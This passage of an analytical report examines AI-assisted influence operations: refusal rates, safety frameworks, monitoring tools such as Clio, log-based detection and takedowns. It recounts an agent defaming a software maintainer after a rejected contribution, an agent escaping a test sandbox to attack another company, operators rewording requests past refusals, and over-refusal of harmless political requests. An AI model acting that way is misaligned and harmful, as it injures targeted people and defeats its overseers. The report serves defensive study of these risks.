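| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

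The choice of provider mattered much more than the size of the model. The most direct request produced the highest compliance, so an operator did not need an elaborate cover story. The three Ministral models made the claim more harmful in over 60% of their responses, for instance by adding invented details. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time but weakened the claim in 35% of cases, so an operator who published its posts automatically would have spread a milder message than intended.

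Refusal rates can also change from one release to the next. Claude Opus 5 complied about 13% of the time, up from about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A deployer who switches to a newer model can't assume that its limits are at least as strict.

These figures are a poor guide to how many campaigns would succeed. Quelle and colleagues tested only English requests and asked for openly promotional posts, which are among the easier requests to refuse. A campaign that asked for help with an ordinary task, such as formatting a spreadsheet, would get it much more than 9% of the time, even from Claude Haiku.

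The problem seems to get harder in longer conversations. In April 2026, Anthropic tested two models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. When Anthropic simulated conversations in which someone built up an influence operation step by step, the rates fell to 94% and 90%, respectively.

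A 6% failure rate is low for a single conversation, but an operator can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten tries would give a 46% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46), and 50 tries would give a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and the provider may close the account long before the fiftieth, so refusals are more useful when the provider also counts how many it has issued to the same customer.

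Operators keep trying after a model refuses. Anthropic describes an Istanbul technology company that used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude refused some of the work, including after it identified one document as material for political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator wanted to name real people as militants so the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator turned to stories based on anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected someone from arrest or worse, even though the propaganda continued.

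### When the agent runs the whole campaign

Providers have begun to test models on entire campaigns as well as single conversations. Before releasing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic checked whether its models could plan and run a multi-step influence operation without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic also tested versions without safeguards to measure their capabilities, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic thought these two models would still need substantial human direction.

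By September, Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Simulated targets are a common weakness in this research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that every model it tested succeeded more than half the time at manipulating a vote, but the voters were also language models.

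The two Anthropic results suggest that refusals are becoming more important as a safeguard. A failure to refuse matters little when the model can't run a campaign. Once it can, refusal may be the only thing inside the agent that prevents one, so a small failure rate becomes more serious.

A good score on one test may not mean that a model will behave well elsewhere. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) covers 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including sales, debate, bargaining and sorting an inbox, and finds that models behave differently depending on the context, with no stable tendency to manipulate. A provider that tests its model on election questions therefore learns rather little about how the same model behaves as a sales agent, and an influence campaign can easily look like sales.

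### Does persuasion belong in a safety framework?

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model crosses a threshold. If a framework includes persuasion, an unusually persuasive model should trigger tighter limits before release. The leading companies disagree about whether to include persuasion.

An early version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its replacement in April 2025, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories, and persuasion is not among them. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

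In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI pointed to its work on standards and state laws for recording where content comes from. It also said that persuasion did not meet its Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He thought OpenAI was treating the dangers of persuasion as mundane and reversible, and he didn't expect them to stay that way as models improved.

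Other reactions were milder. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, generally welcomed the update but objected that the company no longer had to run safety tests on fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. His objection has some force, because extra training was one of the most effective ways to make models more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

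Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. Google DeepMind (2026) described that threshold as exploratory. To test whether manipulation works, its researchers randomly assign people to talk to a model or receive information without AI, then measure changes in their attitudes and behaviour. They also measure how readily a model attempts manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three categories of misuse, alongside cyber attacks and weapons such as chemical and biological ones.

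According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the thresholds in its main safety policy don't cover persuasion, but the company assesses harmful manipulation under a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic uses that framework to comply with a California law and the EU's code of practice for AI models, so regulation has probably helped keep manipulation among the risks it assesses.

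OpenAI's first reason is stronger than its critics acknowledge, because a threshold measures what a model can do, but the damage from a campaign depends heavily on who sees its messages and whether they trust the source. Models already out-argue elite debaters in text, yet most of the operations that providers have caught reached few people. This is a reason to add other measures, but it doesn't explain why a company should stop checking, before release, whether its newest model can run a persuasive campaign by itself.

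A weakness of Google DeepMind's framework is that, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the company can consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, since its own release would then add little risk. Open-weight models are nearly as persuasive as commercial ones, so this reasoning could justify releasing almost any model. The framework also says that some safeguards reduce risk to society only if all the relevant companies adopt similar ones.

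### What limits cost honest campaigners

Suppose one political request in 10,000 comes from an influence operation, and a classifier catches 90% of those requests but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and flag 9,999 honest ones, so more than 99% of the flagged requests would be honest. A provider could set the classifier to flag fewer requests, but it would then miss more of the campaign. The provider could also require several suspicious signs before acting, which is the approach OpenAI describes.

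Evidence is mixed on how much these limits hinder legitimate work. Anthropic's models handled its 300 legitimate requests almost perfectly, including those for campaign material. In the tests by Quelle and colleagues, the most cautious Claude models complied with only about 70% of harmless political requests. Scoring explains part of the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote the post but added unwanted advice about journalism ethics, which the automated judge scored as weakening the claim. A charity could delete the advice in a few seconds, but it would be a nuisance in an agent that publishes automatically.

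Political limits can also turn into censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims but only 18% of those about accurate claims critical of China. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 requests about such critical claims before they reached the model. An organisation campaigning against the detention of Uyghurs would often get no help from these models.

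Marketing is hard to separate from politics because the same people do both. Anthropic describes a user in Kenya who asked for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. Some praised a minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The user used the same process for retail brands. A limit on political content would not have stopped the fake customer posts. Limiting batches to fewer than 50 posts would also have blocked every agency that prepares a month of posts for a bakery. A rule against posing as unconnected members of the public would fit better, but the provider often can't tell who will publish the posts.

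Overcautious models are likely to hurt small groups the most. If a model wrongly refuses to help, a national party can hire writers, but a residents' association with two volunteers may go without. Giving the provider more context would reduce these mistakes but would also reveal more of the group's plans. Toner and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between oversight of agents and privacy, and campaigners who oppose a government have good reason to care about it.

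### Where scope limits do work

Limits are much more useful when the deployer wants them to hold, because the deployer won't try to get round them. For example, a charity opposed to the harbour might give an agent access to its mailing list and social media account, and the agent might misread an instruction and start writing to residents in the name of a local doctor. An approval step would catch the first message, and a rule that the agent may write only in the charity's name would prevent it.

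Limits on permitted actions also help when an outsider hijacks an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an email or web page, and the agent treats it as an instruction. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external test of such attacks, but a careful deployer won't rely on that alone. If the agent has no permission to publish, a successful attack can't make it publish. A cap of 20 posts a day also limits what the attacker can publish, because they have captured one agent and not 300.

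Thieves can also take over a company's access to a model. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An influence operator could want the same access, and would gain even more from a business agent connected to a popular account, since earlier cases suggest that campaigns often lack an existing audience. Stopping an airline's customer-service agent from posting about elections therefore protects an audience that an operator would value, while taking away almost nothing the airline needs.

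Refusals should also deter casual actors, such as a student with no budget or backup plan who wants 200 fake comments for a council election. There is little direct evidence for this, because people who give up after one refusal don't appear in threat reports. The operators who do appear had clients, salaries or a cause, and they could usually find another way to ask.

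## What can action logs reveal, and to whom?

Suppose the harbour contractor has found wording that the model accepts, and its agent is now posting as thirty residents. An action log can help someone notice the campaign, trace it to the people behind it and perhaps deter the next contractor, though it won't stop these posts. It helps only if someone outside the campaign reads it and acts on it.

### What a useful log holds

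*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log entry for every task that one agent hands to another. The entry records the agents involved, the task, the permissions used, the time and the outcome. It also identifies the earlier task that led to this one, so an investigator can trace a published post back to the original instruction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds the agents' intermediate outputs and an identifier that can tell two identical agents apart. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, also want records of who authorised the agent, where it ran and how its settings changed over time.

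For the harbour campaign, the most useful entries would look something like this:

| Entry | Example | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer a post about lorry traffic in the voice of a retired teacher | The deployer and the AI provider |
| Tool call | The command that publishes the reply | The deployer, and the provider if it hosts the tool |
| Account acted on | The retired teacher's account | The deployer and the platform |
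| Time | 7:42 on a Tuesday evening | All three |
| Responsible person | A manager at the contractor, working for the shipping company | The deployer; the provider and platform have only what the person told them at sign-up |

Only the deployer has the whole table, and in this case the deployer is the contractor, who can edit or delete the log. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the remaining evidence is split between the model provider and the platform. For each call to the model, the provider can record the input and output text, the time, the session and the customer's account, but it can't see what the agent then did. The platform can see those actions, but nothing in a post identifies the provider or the customer.

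This split causes trouble even when nobody is hiding anything. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the attack traffic, and the explanation emerged only when the two investigations were connected.

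### Deciding when to like a post

A provider's log can still reveal a lot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political alignment. Claude wrote replies in the appropriate languages and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their content went viral, but the operator seemed to want long-term engagement with fairly moderate political views.

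A platform could have recorded the personas' likes, shares and comments, but not their decisions to ignore a post, because ignoring a post produces no activity to record. Claude's answers covered both, so Anthropic had evidence of how the personas chose their targets as well as what they published. The log was less useful for identifying who was paying. The clients came from several countries, and their messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm a link to any state.

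Other operators have identified themselves. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes three Iranian operations whose users got around its block on Iran with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their institutions, locations and jobs while talking to Claude. OpenAI similarly learned a lot from the internal reports in Dark Clark. In another case, about 70 supposedly independent news sites, with roughly 8,900 articles in 20 languages, all depended on one shared deployment, which let Anthropic connect them to a single customer account and then to a French advertising agency.

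These cases are good evidence that logs help with attribution, but they give little reason to think logs deter operators. The man in Bangladesh who produced fake news with 29 Claude accounts wrote that "no one knows the news is fake," even though the provider could read what he wrote. More cautious operators may have stayed away, but a provider has no way to count them.

### Finding patterns across conversations

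Asking whether a persona should like a post is harmless by itself, so Anthropic had to examine many conversations together. It credits two methods and its classifiers for the April 2025 case.

One of them is Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*. A language model reads each conversation and briefly describes some feature of it, such as the task the user wanted done. Another program converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A standard algorithm uses these numbers to sort the descriptions into groups. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones. An analyst can browse these summaries without reading millions of conversations.

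In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also found real abuse, including a large group of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them.

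The other method is hierarchical summarisation. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues developed it when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, and describe it in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). In their example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and one click isn't enough to tell which. A model therefore summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). Hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, then fit into a single prompt, and the model writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites particular interactions so that a person can check them. Human reviewers compared the individual summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough.

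If the harbour contractor wrote as all thirty residents from one customer account, hierarchical summarisation could reveal that one user was writing as a retired teacher, a fisherman and 28 other people. If the contractor opened a separate account for each resident, Clio might group the thirty accounts because the contractor kept using them to request the same kind of comment about a harbour.

Neither method proves that anyone is hostile. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can miss rare behaviour and can't show that a kind of abuse is absent, and Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone. Before the 2024 American election, Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected risks. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy prohibited.

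### One hostile account in 100,000

As with the classifier for political requests, the main difficulty is false alarms, because hostile accounts are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to an influence operation. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts would produce 95 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so only about 0.1% of its alerts would be correct.

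The provider can do much better by acting only when several signals agree. If the signals are independent and each is as good as the first, the results are as follows:

| Signals that must agree | Hostile accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 3 | 86 | about 10 | 90% |

Each signal multiplies the odds that a flagged account is hostile by 95, the 95% detection rate divided by the 1% false alarm rate. The odds start at 1 to 99,999, and three signals raise them to about 8.6 to 1. But requiring all three means the provider misses about 14 of every 100 hostile accounts instead of 5.

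Signals are independent if an honest account that triggers one is no more likely than any other honest account to trigger the next. Real signals are seldom independent. Suppose a provider looks for accounts that write in many voices, reuse the same template and produce posts in large batches. An agency that handles social media for forty cafés would trigger all three because it posts for many clients. If a fifth of the honest accounts that trigger the first signal also trigger the second, and half of those trigger the third, the provider flags about 10,000 honest accounts instead of 10. The share of correct alerts then drops from 90% to under 1%.

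The signals aren't independent among hostile accounts either. An operator who takes care to avoid one signal will probably avoid others, so requiring all three signals may miss the most skilled campaigns. A fourth signal from the same log may therefore add less than a weaker one from another source, such as a platform's record of which accounts post together. Reviewing accounts in groups also helps, because one investigation can then resolve thirty alerts.

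### What a tip from another company adds

The Kenyan case with the batches of exactly 50 posts, which Anthropic labels GTG-54004, shows how hard it can be to recognise a campaign from requests alone. The user supplied topics, talking points and hashtags, and some posts claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. Apart from the instruction to sound spontaneous, much of the work looked like ordinary marketing.

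Anthropic found the operation after OpenAI told it about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform, which suggests the return of someone OpenAI had already acted against. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordinated activity in Kenya, removed the account and built detectors for its pattern of behaviour. It placed the operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale because the posts had not reached real people outside a network of fake accounts and local influencers.

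A tip helps mainly by reducing the number of accounts to search. Suppose OpenAI's information had narrowed the possibilities to 100 accounts, one of them hostile. The detector would almost certainly flag the hostile account and, on average, one honest account. About half of its flags would then be correct, compared with 0.1% when it searched 10 million accounts, and a person could easily investigate the two flagged accounts.

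Outsiders can provide this help too. Anthropic credits tips in two of the nine influence cases it published in September 2026. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, and led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic attributes the other seven cases to its own detection systems and investigations, so shared tips seem to be a useful supplement to a provider's own work.

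Sharing can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic bans an account because of a tip from OpenAI, and OpenAI then treats the ban as confirmation, the companies may count the same evidence twice. They can reduce that risk by exchanging the evidence along with their conclusions, though this means sharing more information about customers who may be innocent.

### From instruction to exposure

Even if the AI provider and the platform shared everything, they couldn't reconstruct the whole campaign. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social network that keeps a complete record, which shows what such a record would involve.

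The simulation has ordinary users, called civilians, and campaign operators who post through accounts that look like anyone else's. A manager sends the operators private guidance but never posts. When an operator proposes an action, the software checks that the rules allow it and adds it to the network. The feed determines which civilians can see the resulting post. If a civilian comes across it, the software may record an exposure, and a language model rates how relevant and persuasive the post is. A fixed formula then calculates how far that civilian's opinion moves on a scale from 0 to 10, based partly on how much the civilian trusts the source and how often they have already seen the post.

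The researchers paired each run with another that had the same civilians but no operators or manager. They measured a campaign's effect as

effect = change in opinion with the campaign − change in opinion without it.

The main experiments used 13 pairs of runs. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and the campaign run in each pair also had 1,000 operators. A campaign against public institutions lowered trust in them by 0.34 points. A campaign with two aims raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. The researchers also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators to show that the software could handle that scale.

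These numbers apply only to simulated audiences. Olejnik and colleagues chose the formula that determined how the simulated civilians' opinions changed, and a language model supplied several of its inputs. The researchers say the results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

The list of records is what carries over to real investigations. In the campaign against public institutions, 90% of the exposures that the software processed changed a civilian's opinion, compared with about a third for trust in Russia. An investigator who counted only posts would have missed that difference. In a real campaign, the contractor would hold the manager's guidance, and the AI provider might hold some of it. The platform would hold the posts and much of the information about who saw them. Nobody would have a record of what each resident thought of a post, or an identical town without the campaign to compare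 with.

### Identifiers for agents

Several researchers have proposed giving each agent an identifier, so that investigators can connect its actions to a responsible person. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests one for every "instance", roughly one user's session with a model. The identifier could link to information such as the company running the system, any previous incidents and the other instances it has created.

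Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an AI instance to run an influence campaign, and the instance creates many others that each target one person. If every new instance's identifier links back to the original, an investigator who finds one can trace it to that instance and look for the rest. Chan and colleagues also suggest hiding sensitive details from most people. For example, a website might see that an agent has a valid identifier, while only government authorities could learn the user's name.

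Existing credentials provide some identification. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) mentions the keys and tokens that let software use an online service, but these usually work for only one service, and an internet address may not identify a particular agent. Someone could also steal or forge an identifier, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures would help against forgery, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such systems would be effective or practical at scale.

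A more basic problem is that agents in influence operations pretend to be people. The retired teacher's account has no reason to present an agent identifier, and the lack of one isn't suspicious, because a real retired teacher wouldn't have one either. Chan and colleagues also recommend that services continue to admit agents without identifiers. Identifiers would therefore be most useful for honest agents, and for finding the rest of a campaign when an operator has used a service that attaches them automatically.

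Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent that doesn't cooperate. An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it. In the harbour case, this might be a reply to the retired teacher that mentions an unusual product name. If an agent runs the account, it will probably pass the reply to its model, and the provider can search a short period of its logs for the name and find the customer. A careful operator might rewrite incoming messages before passing them to the model, so the researchers also tested signals that combine features such as topic and tone, which are hard to remove without making the agent worse at its task. They report near-perfect detection when operators weren't trying to hide and good results when they were.

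This could close much of the gap between what a platform sees and what a provider sees. It requires the provider's cooperation, and an investigator who doesn't know which provider to ask may have to ask several. A government could also use it to identify an anonymous critic who relies on an AI model to answer messages. Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis and record them, but people will disagree about which governments and reasons qualify.

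### Privacy, retention and models without an outside log

The logs that can expose a propaganda campaign also contain other people's medical questions and business plans. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it tells the models to leave out private details and discards groups of conversations from too few users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested these protections on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. An attacker who added conversations to the data could make the summaries reveal another user's illness. Knowing only that person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker succeeded in up to 65% of cases.

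Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers about several protections it was considering. In 2026 it let three outside institutions study Claude usage through the system and commissioned an additional privacy audit of the data it shared with them. The auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover an attacker who knows how a study works and adds conversations to influence it.

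Searches for abuse have fewer of these protections. Anthropic keeps small groups in the results, skips the final check for private information and can link results to individual accounts, which it needs to do to ban anyone. Privacy depends on limiting access to a few authorised staff. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for catching influence operations, but it requires users to trust the company as well as its software.

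Deleting logs protects users but also destroys evidence. Anthropic excludes some trusted organisations from Clio's safety searches because it has agreed not to retain their data. The tracing method proposed by Chocron and colleagues works only while the provider still has the relevant log. A campaign may build its personas for months before anyone becomes suspicious, and by then the logs of its early instructions may be gone. Longer retention would help investigators but also leave more data for a thief or a hostile government to obtain.

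An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no log with a provider, but many customers use such models through hosting companies, which also keep account records. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators tend to choose hosted models because they are convenient and more capable. They cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on roughly thirty targets. The argument is weaker for influence operations, because writing short comments as a retired teacher is much easier than breaking into a network. If the harbour contractor can make do with a model run in its own office, outside investigators must start with records from the platforms where its fake residents post.

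## Does shutting down the agent stop the campaign?

An AI provider that finds the harbour campaign in its logs can close the contractor's account within minutes. The thirty invented residents will still have their social media accounts, their followers and everything they have posted. If the contractor has already scheduled next week's posts, those will appear as well. "Shutting down" can mean at least five different actions:

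| Action | Who can take it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt one run of the agent | The deployer, or the provider if it hosts the agent | Seconds | The accounts, the scheduled posts and any other agents; the operator can restart this one |
| Revoke a key | The key's owner or the provider | Seconds, once someone notices the misuse | Agents that use other keys or other models |
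| Ban a customer | The provider | Minutes, after an investigation that may take months | Everything outside the provider's service |
| Withdraw a model | The provider, sometimes on a government's orders | Hours or days | Older models, competitors' models and any open-weight copies |
| Remove a network from a platform | The platform | Minutes, once it has identified the accounts | The agent, the campaign's websites and its accounts elsewhere |

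Stopping an agent in the middle of a legitimate task can cause problems. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent only two invitations when its user stops it. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that warns the two invitees. There is no reason to give an influence campaign this kind of fallback, and stopping it abruptly may even help investigators. If thirty supposed residents all break off their conversations in the same minute, the platform has a good clue that one system was running them.

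Revoking a key is the easiest decision to make on weak evidence, because an honest owner can quickly replace it. Tang and Saadé point out that defenders can often revoke access before they know who is behind an attack, and they recommend continually reassessing an agent's authorisation based on its behaviour. But someone has to notice the misuse first, and the criminals who stole AI keys were able to use one of them for about three weeks.

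Banning a customer does more, but a campaign may hardly need the AI. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users were writing for Russian state media, including RT and several branches of Sputnik. Claude did a sub-editor's work for newsrooms that already had professional staff and an audience. The ban made those newsrooms less productive but couldn't stop them from operating.

Withdrawing a model affects the most people but may not affect the campaign at all. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off its Fable 5 model for everyone within days of releasing it. The security writer Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it, and the company couldn't tell them apart from Americans. The influence operations that Anthropic reported that September ran on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used Fable,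 so their operators could have kept working while Fable was off.

Only the platform can remove what the audience sees. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists 40 YouTube channels that the company closed in January for coordinated posts in Bengali supporting the Bangladeshi government, and another 57 that supported Bangladesh and criticised India. Platforms often have to repeat such removals. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the company closed eight Russia-linked channels that criticised Moldova, as well as five other channels and a blog with similar content.

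### Videos queued a month ahead

The Bangladeshi operation that Anthropic labels GTG-54006, which had 29 Claude accounts, could keep publishing after a ban. One person in Gaibandha District ran it, using a custom program to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image-generator prompts from Claude. The totals of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories come to about 100 batches.

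Claude can't generate images, so the operator probably took the prompts to another company's model. The stories became audio and then video, intended for rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. The operator wanted them to be simple enough for "even village people" to understand. Anthropic found no evidence that the party had directed or paid for the work.

A second program uploaded the videos to YouTube on a schedule set at least a month ahead, using an automation service unrelated to Anthropic. Banning the 29 accounts stopped the next batch of stories but not the uploads already scheduled. Viewers see a gap only if the operator takes longer to set up new AI accounts than the queue lasts. For example, an operator with 30 days of videos in reserve who needs three days to set up new accounts can keep posting without interruption.

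YouTube could have cancelled the queue if it had known which channels to look at. Anthropic had seen matching videos on several channels and gave the platforms technical details of the operation, but it couldn't identify all the channels involved. It found no sign that the videos had reached a wider audience. Anthropic expected the operator to try again with new accounts, and built detectors for the same pattern of behaviour.

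### How Stop News came back

An operation that OpenAI named "Stop News" continued after Meta and OpenAI removed its accounts. Meta announced in August 2024 that it had removed the operation's Facebook accounts. *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes how OpenAI used clues in Meta's report to find a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that probably belonged to a marketing company. The users had produced cartoons, comments for X, and articles for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared what it knew with platforms and authorities.

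A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the operators had been using ChatGPT again for the same supposed news outlets and had spread their work over more tools. They used ChatGPT to write video scripts and then a prompt for each short section, apparently so that another company's model could produce the pictures. An AI-generated newsreader, apparently not made with OpenAI's models, praised Russia on TikTok.

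It is unclear when, or whether, the operation stopped. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, reported in June 2025 that the websites seemed to have been inactive since December, according to AFP's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*. But by January the newsreader had appeared on a TikTok channel that didn't use the Stop News name, so anyone watching only the websites would have thought the campaign was over.

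The revived campaign still had a small audience. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. OpenAI also lowered its rating of the original operation from Category Three to Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Notices on the websites of a Welsh school and a Yorkshire church had advertised partnerships with the fake news sites, but later research suggested that the operators had added them by exploiting flaws in the websites. A campaign with so few real followers loses little when a company bans it, so it can easily start again.

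### How much of the time is a campaign running?

A simple formula helps to compare faster detection with slower rebuilding. If a campaign runs for D days before someone catches it and then needs R days to rebuild, then

share of time active = D ÷ (D + R).

| Days before detection (D) | Days to rebuild (R) | Share of time active | Takedowns per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 30 | 3 | 91% | 11 |
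| 60 | 30 | 67% | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 61 |
| 60 | 60 | 50% | 3 |

Only the ratio of D to R affects the result, so catching a campaign twice as fast has the same effect as making it take twice as long to rebuild. But faster detection requires more takedowns. To keep a campaign that rebuilds in three days offline half the time, investigators would have to catch it within three days, 61 times a year. If rebuilding took 60 days, three takedowns a year would achieve the same, with far fewer chances to ban the wrong person. Most operators can quickly replace a banned AI account or switch to an open-weight model, so the best way to slow them down is probably to make social media accounts and audiences harder to replace.

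Real rebuilding times are hard to measure. The French advertising agency that Anthropic caught running about 70 fake news sites had registered them over ten weeks, or roughly one a day. At that rate, replacing them all would take another ten weeks, but the agency could have had a handful running within a week. Investigators also can't always tell a returning campaign from a new one. OpenAI noticed that an account in its Tech and Tariffs case had posted the same images as an operation it exposed in October 2025, but didn't consider this enough to prove a connection.

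The formula undervalues fast detection because it counts a campaign's first day as equal to its sixtieth. New accounts have few followers and look suspicious. The election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia had its fake accounts behave like ordinary ones for a while before using them. If accounts need 40 days of this preparation, a campaign that lasts 60 days and takes three to rebuild has 20 useful days in every 63, or 32%. If investigators catch it after 30 days, it has none. An operator can get around this by preparing spare accounts in advance, as long as the social media platform doesn't find those too.

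Dividing a campaign into separate clusters of accounts makes it much harder to silence completely. Suppose there are five clusters, each active half the time, and investigators find them independently. The chance that all five are down on a given day is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

If investigators instead removed all five clusters together each time, and each took just as long to rebuild, the campaign would be silent half the time. The average number of active clusters would be 2.5 in both cases, so removing them together doesn't by itself reduce the total amount of propaganda. It helps because no surviving cluster can direct followers to the replacements, and because the operator gets no warning. It also lets investigators choose when the campaign goes silent. If the harbour contractor needs 30 days to rebuild, removing everything a week before the vote keeps the campaign silent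 until the vote is over.

The drawback is that investigators may have to leave known accounts running while they look for the rest. They also need help from other companies. In a case OpenAI described in February 2026, Meta had tipped it off about a Russian network that was using ChatGPT to write commentary for African audiences under a fictitious academic's name, ADF Magazine reports. Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages, according to Vanguard. By then, some of the articles had appeared on other sites, including Microsoft's news portal MSN.

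### Who could have stopped MJ Rathbun?

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, popular software for drawing charts. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in every contribution. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recounts that the agent then looked into his history and personal information and posted an article, with some invented details, accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

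Shambaugh called this an "autonomous influence operation". It differed from the others described here because the agent was open about being an AI and tried to change one person's decision. But the person responsible for the agent was hidden, which made it hard to stop.

That person came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They had set the agent up with OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, and rarely supervised it. They denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a person had only pretended to be an agent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI,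 thought an agent might well do this by itself but noted that a person could easily have prompted it.

The operator could have stopped the agent at any time but left it running for six days after the attack. When the agent reported that people were objecting, the operator told it to "act more professional". If the operator's account is true, an approval step before each post would probably have prevented the article, but it would have made no difference if the operator wanted the attack.

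Any company supplying a model could have cut off the agent's access to it. But the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did, and the agent could have continued with another company's model. The developers of OpenClaw had no way to shut the agent down, because the software was already on other people's machines.

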